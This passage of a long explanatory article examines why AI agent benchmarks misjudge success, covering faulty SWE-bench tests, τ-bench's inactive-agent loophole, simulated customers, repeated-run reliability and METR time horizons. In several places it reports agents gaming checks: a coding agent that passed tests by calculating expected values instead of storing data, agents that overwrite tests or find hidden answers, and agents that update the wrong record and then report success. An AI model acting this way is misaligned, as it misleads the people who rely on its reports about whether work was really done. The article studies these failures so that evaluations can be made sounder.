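Ten tasks is a small sample, and so is the main study's 50. All the tasks are in Python, whereas the compiler for a language such as Rust might catch some overconfident edits. Newer models have superseded all four of these, so the table above is not a guide to choosing a model today. The study still shows that an agent can have a nearly perfect submit rate whether it fixes most bugs or very few.

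### Tests that reject correct fixes

The resolve rate is a much better measure than the submit rate, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the tests. Epoch AI, a research group, once estimated that between 5% and 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher figure from an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82.

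That percentage applies to tasks that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests passed only if the fix was written in a particular way. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't include that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the task description. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single issue, but its tests check all three issues that the developers' original patch fixed.

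If the 50 tasks in Mehta's study were typical, about eight of them had serious faults like these. Mehta found eight tasks that no model resolved on any run and calls them "interpretation traps", in which the obvious reading of the issue leads away from the real fix. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, but a faulty test would also cause a competent agent to fail on every run, even with sensible patches. Some of GPT-5's 19 silent failures may therefore have been correct fixes.

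OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three recent models for memorized material over up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and solution when given only its identifier. For the Astropy task that Claude 4.5 Sonnet got wrong five times in Mehta's study, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the exact lines that the developers had deleted.

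Memory can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the software had gained this parameter in a later version. Such a test favours models that remember the answer over models that work only from the description. In the six months to early 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it.

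OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but soon withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review by engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. If so, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

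### Tests that pass wrong fixes

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gave little evidence about lenient tests, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed, and bad patches that a lenient test accepts are counted as passes. The audit of SWE-bench Pro did find tests that check too little of the requested feature and so pass incomplete fixes. The engineers applied this label to 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review applied it to 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, which suggests that missing tests are harder to spot than unreasonable ones.

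Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an extreme case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent had made a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request, about six times faster. The new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The values in the tests followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up. An overseer who saw only the speed and the number of tests passed would have seen excellent results, even though the database no longer worked.

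Lorica uses two terms from Stoica and colleagues to explain what went wrong. The requirement gap is what people intend but leave out of the written specification. Here, nobody had specified that the database must keep whatever value a user supplies. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use, where users store values that no program can predict. "Model" in this term means a representation of the operating environment, not an AI model.

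Closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other. A written rule that the database must store data would have changed nothing if the tests still used predictable values. Tests with random values would have exposed this shortcut, but perhaps not one that kept the data in memory and lost it when the machine restarted. This is a second-hand account of one incident, so it illustrates what a passing test can miss, but we can't infer from it how often this happens. Whether to treat such a shortcut as deliberate cheating is a separate question.

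### What maintainers would accept

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of people who maintain the software. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

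The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. Human review is therefore a noisy criterion here, as it was for the customer service episodes that Im and a colleague labelled. METR allowed for the noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

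After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches by AI models about as often as good patches by people. Even if that is only roughly true, the gap is too large to attribute to fussy reviewers.

METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests, and counted the rest as rejected. OpenAI's audit suggests that some failing patches may have been correct. METR checked patches that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, and found only one issue where a maintainer would have accepted the fix. The sample wasn't random and was too small to rule out a considerably higher rate.

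To judge whether the agent fixed the bug, the reasons for rejection matter more than the total. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed it. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers' acceptance therefore measures something broader than correctness, roughly whether the patch is ready to use. A manager estimating how much work an agent saves should count every rejection, because somebody has to tidy up the code, but an auditor checking whether the software works should ignore complaints about style.

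Acceptance rates can also hide progress. The share of accepted patches barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which is an improvement in fixing bugs.

METR also converted both measures into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures involve extrapolation because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference between them robust. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard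 error of 12.1, when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

These results don't rule out that agents can write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could resolve many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

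### OpenAI's 46% of research tasks

Agents working inside a company usually have no prepared tests to pass, so the company needs another way to judge whether they succeeded. OpenAI faced this problem in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, which measured how much coding agents were speeding up its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed "without human intervention" 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

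To count toward the 46%, a task had to succeed without anyone stepping in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, explains how the company judged success at that point. An AI agent classified the outcomes of sessions in which researchers had given work to coding agents. The analysis covered only tasks for which a ground-truth outcome could be found, and it excluded cases where the outcome remained uncertain. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these rules may have changed.

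Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort a measured success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks, the classifier can't settle 300 of them, and agents completed 322 of the other 700 (46%) unaided. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the uncertain tasks succeeded unaided, to 62%, if all of them did. Silent failures may be especially common among the uncertain cases, because they leave so little evidence that anything went wrong.

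The classifier can also make mistakes about the cases it does settle. Im's experiment with customer service agents showed that an AI judge can give the same verdict nearly every time and still pass hundreds of failures. OpenAI's classifier may be far better than that judge, and it works on different tasks, but measuring its accuracy requires a comparison with careful human review. OpenAI describes metrics of this kind as "complex to develop and validate".

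Whether or not the 46% is accurate, the remaining 54% includes tasks that succeeded with human help, so it is not a failure rate. OpenAI said in its September report that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that more than 70% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks eventually succeeded.

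OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded without help on different types of work between August and mid-October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. According to the summary attached to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI's estimate doesn't support that claim, because the 75% would include any task where a researcher corrected the agent once and then got working code.

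The doubling since March does not isolate a change in capability because, according to a warning from OpenAI reported by EconoTimes, researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The rates differ so much between types of work that a change in the mix could raise the average. If agents spent half their tasks on monitoring and half on serving code, the two rates would average 52%. With three quarters on monitoring, the average would be 65.5%, even though the agents were no better at either job. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. Changes in assignments could also lower the average, if researchers who trusted the agents more began to give them harder problems.

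A change in the mix probably can't explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%, especially since the rate for longer tasks rose even faster. The figures are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's researchers could leave agents alone with many more multi-hour tasks in October than in March. A research manager could use them to plan how much supervision such work needs. A regulator who wanted to know how often an agent finished a task, reported success and was wrong would instead need a human audit of a random sample that included the uncertain cases.

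## Airline booking tests: inactive agents, simulated customers and repeated runs

A customer service agent changes records in a company's database, so a test can compare the final records with the correct ones. Sierra, which builds such agents, released a benchmark of this kind, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), in June 2024. *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of a later version, calls the benchmark the de facto standard for researchers, model builders and businesses.

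The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, a second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. The agent sees what the customer types, a policy document, and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. On some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a price. The agent passes only if the database matches and any required text appears; a polite or plausible account of what it did doesn't count. Many live services instead count resolved conversations.

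### How an inactive agent passes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran τ-bench with an agent that stops immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, or 19 of the 50, and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The inactive agent passes like this:

1. A customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the policy says the ticket is non-refundable.
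2. A competent agent would look up the booking, apply the policy and refuse, without changing any records.
3. The answer key is therefore an unchanged database, and this task has no required text.
4. The inactive agent never looks up the booking or answers the customer, so the database stays as it was.
5. The database matches the answer key, and the benchmark records a success.

The test should include requests that an agent ought to refuse, because an agent that grants every request would cost an airline a lot of money. However, the check gives the same score to an agent that refuses and one that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues say that this overestimates performance by 38%, but subtracting that amount from every agent's score would penalize agents that properly refused. It is better to treat 38% as the score that an agent can get with no ability at all.

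Several well-known models scored below the inactive agent's 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 scored 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. To score below 38%, a model must fail some of the tasks that the inactive agent passes, and on most of those it can fail only by changing a record that it should have left alone. A buyer would learn more from separate scores for tasks that require a change to the database and tasks that require a refusal. The inactive agent would score 0% on the first group and close to 100% on the second.

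Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that copies the entire database into its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The inactive agent also passes most of these tasks. Copying the database added only 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, where the search for required text found a match in the copied data.

Both experiments were part of the work on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for people who build or use tests of agents. It separates two conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task should measure. Outcome validity means the benchmark records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings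 in how their developers reported results. The table shows some of the flaws they measured.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Serves customers | Silence counts as a correct refusal | An inactive agent gets 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Writes software | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can get 100% without solving anything |
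| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics chips | The tests vary the input's values but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Uses websites | Loose text matching, and an AI judge that nobody had validated | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | Websites changed after the developers wrote the tests | 28 points too low for one agent on browser tasks |

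In one WebArena task, the correct answer was a journey time of 63 minutes. An agent answered with two legs of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53, and the AI judge accepted it.

One item on the checklist is for developers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This test is very easy to run and would have exposed the problem with τ-bench at once.

The flaw persisted in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked the scoring of 146 of its airline and banking tasks. For each task, they started from the correct sequence of actions and made wrong versions by leaving out a step or slightly changing a value. They also made harmless variants, for instance by adding an unnecessary lookup, and tested an agent that did nothing. On 89 tasks, the scoring judged every version correctly. On another 33, it rejected the inactive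 agent but caught only 53% of the wrong versions on average. On 23 airline tasks, the inactive agent still earned full marks.

The scoring accepted all the harmless variants. But Zhang and colleagues derived the variants from the answer key, so their test couldn't show whether the key was right.

### Correct work marked as failure

The answer key was often wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task in which the key has the agent send a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows a certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wants neither. An agent therefore passes only if it breaks the policy by sending the certificate. In a retail task, the key has the agent exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option.

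The search for required text can also reject correct work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a case from τ²-bench in which a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The agent made all the right changes to the database and correctly answered $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations ($402 and $306). It failed because the benchmark searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

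Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, estimated how common such errors are. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They used these patterns to write instructions for AI judges, which assessed from the record of each conversation whether the agent deserved to pass, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same problems, and Rabanser and colleagues credit them with identifying 24 faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own, so the agreement is good evidence that about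 half the tasks were faulty.

Kirgis and colleagues counted a task as solved only if an agent succeeded on all five runs. By that measure, 13 models solved an average of 10.4 of the 50 tasks in the full set (20.8%) and 10 of the 25 sound tasks (40.0%). The average model therefore solved fewer than one of the 25 faulty tasks.

The doubling calls for caution because the search started from tasks that agents failed, which made it much better at finding answer keys that reject good work than keys that accept bad work. Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail also raises the average score, even if the tasks are sound. The manual check makes it likely that most of the removed tasks were faulty, but 40% may still be too high because an inactive agent could pass some of the remaining tasks.

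Correcting an answer key can even help an inactive agent. After Cuadron and colleagues fixed the certificate task, the right response was to look up the customer's details and change nothing, so an agent that does nothing would now pass the database check on that task too.

Cuadron and colleagues released their corrections as τ-Bench Verified. Rabanser and colleagues use only the 26 airline tasks without known faults. Sierra has put fixes from outside audits and other contributors, including Amazon and Anthropic, into τ³-Bench, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates to March 2026. Sierra published detailed notes on the changes, but when a vendor quotes a "τ-bench airline" score without the version, readers aren't told that the test has changed and can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or a better answer key.

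### Simulated and real customers

Even with a perfect answer key, the simulated customers might not behave like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench's retail tasks by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a range of almost 9 points for the same agent.

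That range comes from comparing simulators with one another. To compare them with people, Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted tasks into six difficulty levels by how many of five runs the agent had completed with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks from each level, 18 in all. Each participant played the customer on four of these tasks.

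With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated rate of 50% that an even mix of the six levels gives by design. The gaps were larger at some levels. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap, ignoring its direction and weighting each level by the number of human attempts, was 15.1 percentage points.

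Chance explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs, so some "impossible" tasks would look easier if someone repeated the simulation. Chance doesn't explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks. People may also have caused failures by forgetting to make one of the requests in their instructions. An airline should care about those failures too, since its customers leave things out.

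The simulation also matched some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between people and simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the lower figure comes from only 22 people. An operator who relied on the simulated score would not see the dialect gap. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

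Simulated users can still be hard to spot. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents, four annotators saw pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulated user who sounds like a person may not produce the same success rate as one. Seshadri and colleagues, though, found that their simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than people.

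A simulated customer's approval isn't a good substitute for checking the result either. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who asked for a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. The simulated version of this user responded about as positively to an agent that supplied only prompts for making the images as to one that supplied the files. τ-bench avoids this problem because its simulated customer doesn't decide whether the agent passes.

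Real customers will also push harder than most simulated ones. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 valid airline tasks in which the simulated customer is instructed to press for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline whose customers often argue should weight those tasks more heavily than the benchmark does.

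### At least one success, or success every time

Researchers often have an agent attempt each task several times and report one of two figures, each averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and its runs are independent. A second agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

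| Measure | 90% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one run | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Chance that eight random customers with different requests all get the right result | 43% | 43% |

Pass@8 is useful when somebody can easily check all eight attempts and discard the bad ones, as with software patches that have good tests. It is much less useful for an agent that handles bookings, because an airline can't make eight attempts at a customer's cancellation and keep only the best one. Pass^8 shows whether an agent that handled a request correctly once will keep doing so. If pass^8 is close to the ordinary success rate, the failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which staff can take over.

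The last row shows a common misreading of pass^8, which measures repeated success on the same request. A pass^8 of 90% does not mean there is a 90% chance that eight customers in a row will all get good service. To estimate how many customers will get a wrong result, the operator needs the ordinary success rate.

These probabilities have to be estimated from recorded runs. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failures. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Both estimates are then averaged over all tasks.

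Requiring an agent to pass a task on all k runs doesn't fix a scoring rule that gives credit for doing nothing. The inactive agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% on the original airline tasks for any value of k. The 13 models that Kirgis and colleagues examined averaged 20.8% at k = 5.

### Valid tool calls and wrong records

The largest of these repeated-run studies is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and several universities. It introduces a test environment called ThinkingBox and 507 business workflows, covering retail, hotel and travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. A simulated customer or employee makes a request and reveals further facts only when the agent asks. The benchmark then checks the database for wrong, missing or extra changes. On 30 tasks, it also checks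 the agent's final message. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

| Model | Success on one run | All 20 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The two models' single-run scores differ by about 15 points, but their chances of succeeding every time differ by a factor of more than four. If Claude Opus 5 had an equal and independent chance of success on every task, it would have completed about 0.03% of them 20 times out of 20. It completed nearly half, so it must be very dependable on some tasks and weak on others. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks, but it also failed at least once on most of these, so its results were mixed on more than three quarters of all tasks, which is harder for an operator to manage than Claude Opus 5's pattern.

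Li and colleagues emphasise that many failed runs end cleanly after valid actions that changed the database, so a valid tool call is poor evidence that the agent did the job. For example, an agent can call the right function but update the wrong customer's record, then report success. They classified each failed run by its main observable sign. On average across 14 models, 10.3% of failures were "wrong state updates", in which the agent changed a record but the result didn't meet the task's requirements. About 80% of failures involved tool problems, such as a failed lookup or a rejected request that the agent didn't recover from.

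The share of failures that were clean but wrong updates varies a lot between models. It was 27.8% for o3-pro, which failed about four runs in five, so roughly 22% of all its runs ended this way. For Claude Opus 5 it was 2.0%, or about 0.7% of all runs, so these updates are uncommon among the strongest models. The figures are probably too low, because each failed run got only one label. If an agent hit a tool error, carried on as though the step had worked, and left a wrong record, the run could be labelled a tool problem instead.

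A company can find most failures by watching for tool errors only if successful runs have far fewer of these errors, because a good agent may also get an error, correct its request and finish the job.

Cuadron and colleagues offer a different reason to watch the steps that change records. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success fell by 96% for each such step it took above or below the number in the answer key, but by only 19% for each lookup above or below. Part of this difference is built in, because τ-bench scores the final state of the database and ignores lookups. Adding a check to the steps that change records is still sensible, since they make up only 14% to 18% of all steps. Cuadron and colleagues had the agent ask the user for confirmation before each one.

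### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, whose outcome consistency formula appeared earlier, argue that even success rates measured over repeated runs leave out much of what makes an agent dependable. They define twelve metrics in four groups, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions, and in the resources they use |
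| Robustness | How much of the original success rate remains when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether confidence is higher for successes than failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how severe its breaches are |

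They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. Each model ran every task five times under normal conditions. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, altered data formats, and tools that had a 20% chance of failing. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence.

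Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent were worse. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

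Faulty answer keys had also distorted some of these measures. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full airline set with results on the 26 sound tasks, and calibration improved most noticeably on the sound tasks. If the key marks a correct answer wrong, an agent that was rightly confident in it looks overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate measure, because a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, but an agent that sometimes fails can improve its success rate while its consistency score falls. Under their formula, an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64. If its chance rises to 50%, its consistency falls to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only at 90%.

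That property complicates the paper's finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. But small models may also score well because they fail the hard tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistency. A reliability score is informative only alongside the success rate, because the inactive agent would get a perfect score for outcome consistency, and broken tools or reworded instructions wouldn't affect its success rate.

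Another objection is that some of these qualities aren't always desirable. An auditor may want an agent to process every refund through the same steps, but a writing assistant doesn't need to work in the same order each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users leave out the metrics for the mix and order of actions.

The study also has practical limits. It covers two benchmarks, uses one software set-up for each, and relies on an AI judge to find safety breaches. It also set randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in a service that uses a higher setting.

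Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that work with less supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if a person reviews each proposed refund. If the agent issues refunds itself, an airline with 1,000 requests a day would have about 100 wrong results to find and no reliable sign of which requests they came from.

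## Cheating runs counted as success, failure or nothing

The inactive agent in the airline test passed because of a gap in the scoring, and some agents exploit such gaps more actively. A coding agent may uncover the hidden tests, or find the expected answer on the test machine, and get a passing score without doing the work. Whoever runs the test then has to decide whether to count that run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. METR faced this decision in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the choice, METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

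### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes three steps for finding the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time:

1. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If METR has no usable human times, a researcher estimates the length.
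2. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones.

The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes.

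### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the measure as "the longest task that the model can complete". That is too generous, because a model fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, though it also succeeds at some longer ones. In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the measure's main developers that corrects several such misreadings.

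A two-hour horizon describes task difficulty, measured by the time a person would need. It does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

A 50% horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that a manager can safely delegate every task shorter than that. According to the note, some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes do serious damage and are hard to spot. An agent with a two-hour horizon may reach that rate only on much shorter tasks. Success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

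The human times also come from people who were new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Horizons also vary with the type of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter when METR applied the same method to tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

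An operator who wants dependable work might ask for the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Applying the formula to the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 gives roughly 20 seconds, but this result depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on anything METR observed.

METR says it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly. Even 300 tasks would distinguish a 99% success rate from a 98% rate only roughly, since the first means about three failures and the second about six. METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

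The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If broken tests made 2% of them impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed that few test suites are that clean.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. This is plausible, but those two trends are weaker evidence for it than independent estimates would be. According to the January note, the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from one curve with only two parameters.

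### How much the curve affects the result

The 50% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve, especially when there are few tasks near the 50% point. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. It had solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

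METR (2026) later found a mistake in its fitting method. An extra term penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer, which exaggerates the horizon. METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026 without changing the definition of the horizon, and recorded the correction in a dated log. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

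More troublingly, the same post describes how an agent can improve and still get a shorter 50% horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, with its other results unchanged, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fit much flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon. A buyer comparing agents by this metric could therefore prefer one because it fails more easy tasks.

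Other reasonable choices matter about as much:

| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% shorter |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Little change for most, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter for leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

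The last row is especially uncertain because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Alexander Barry estimated in an online comment that about five of METR's 30 longest tasks have real human times.

Most of these changes stay within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors of this size hardly affect the conclusion that horizons have grown hugely over several years, but they make it pointless to rank two leading models that differ by 20%. Since May 2026, METR has also warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

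### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

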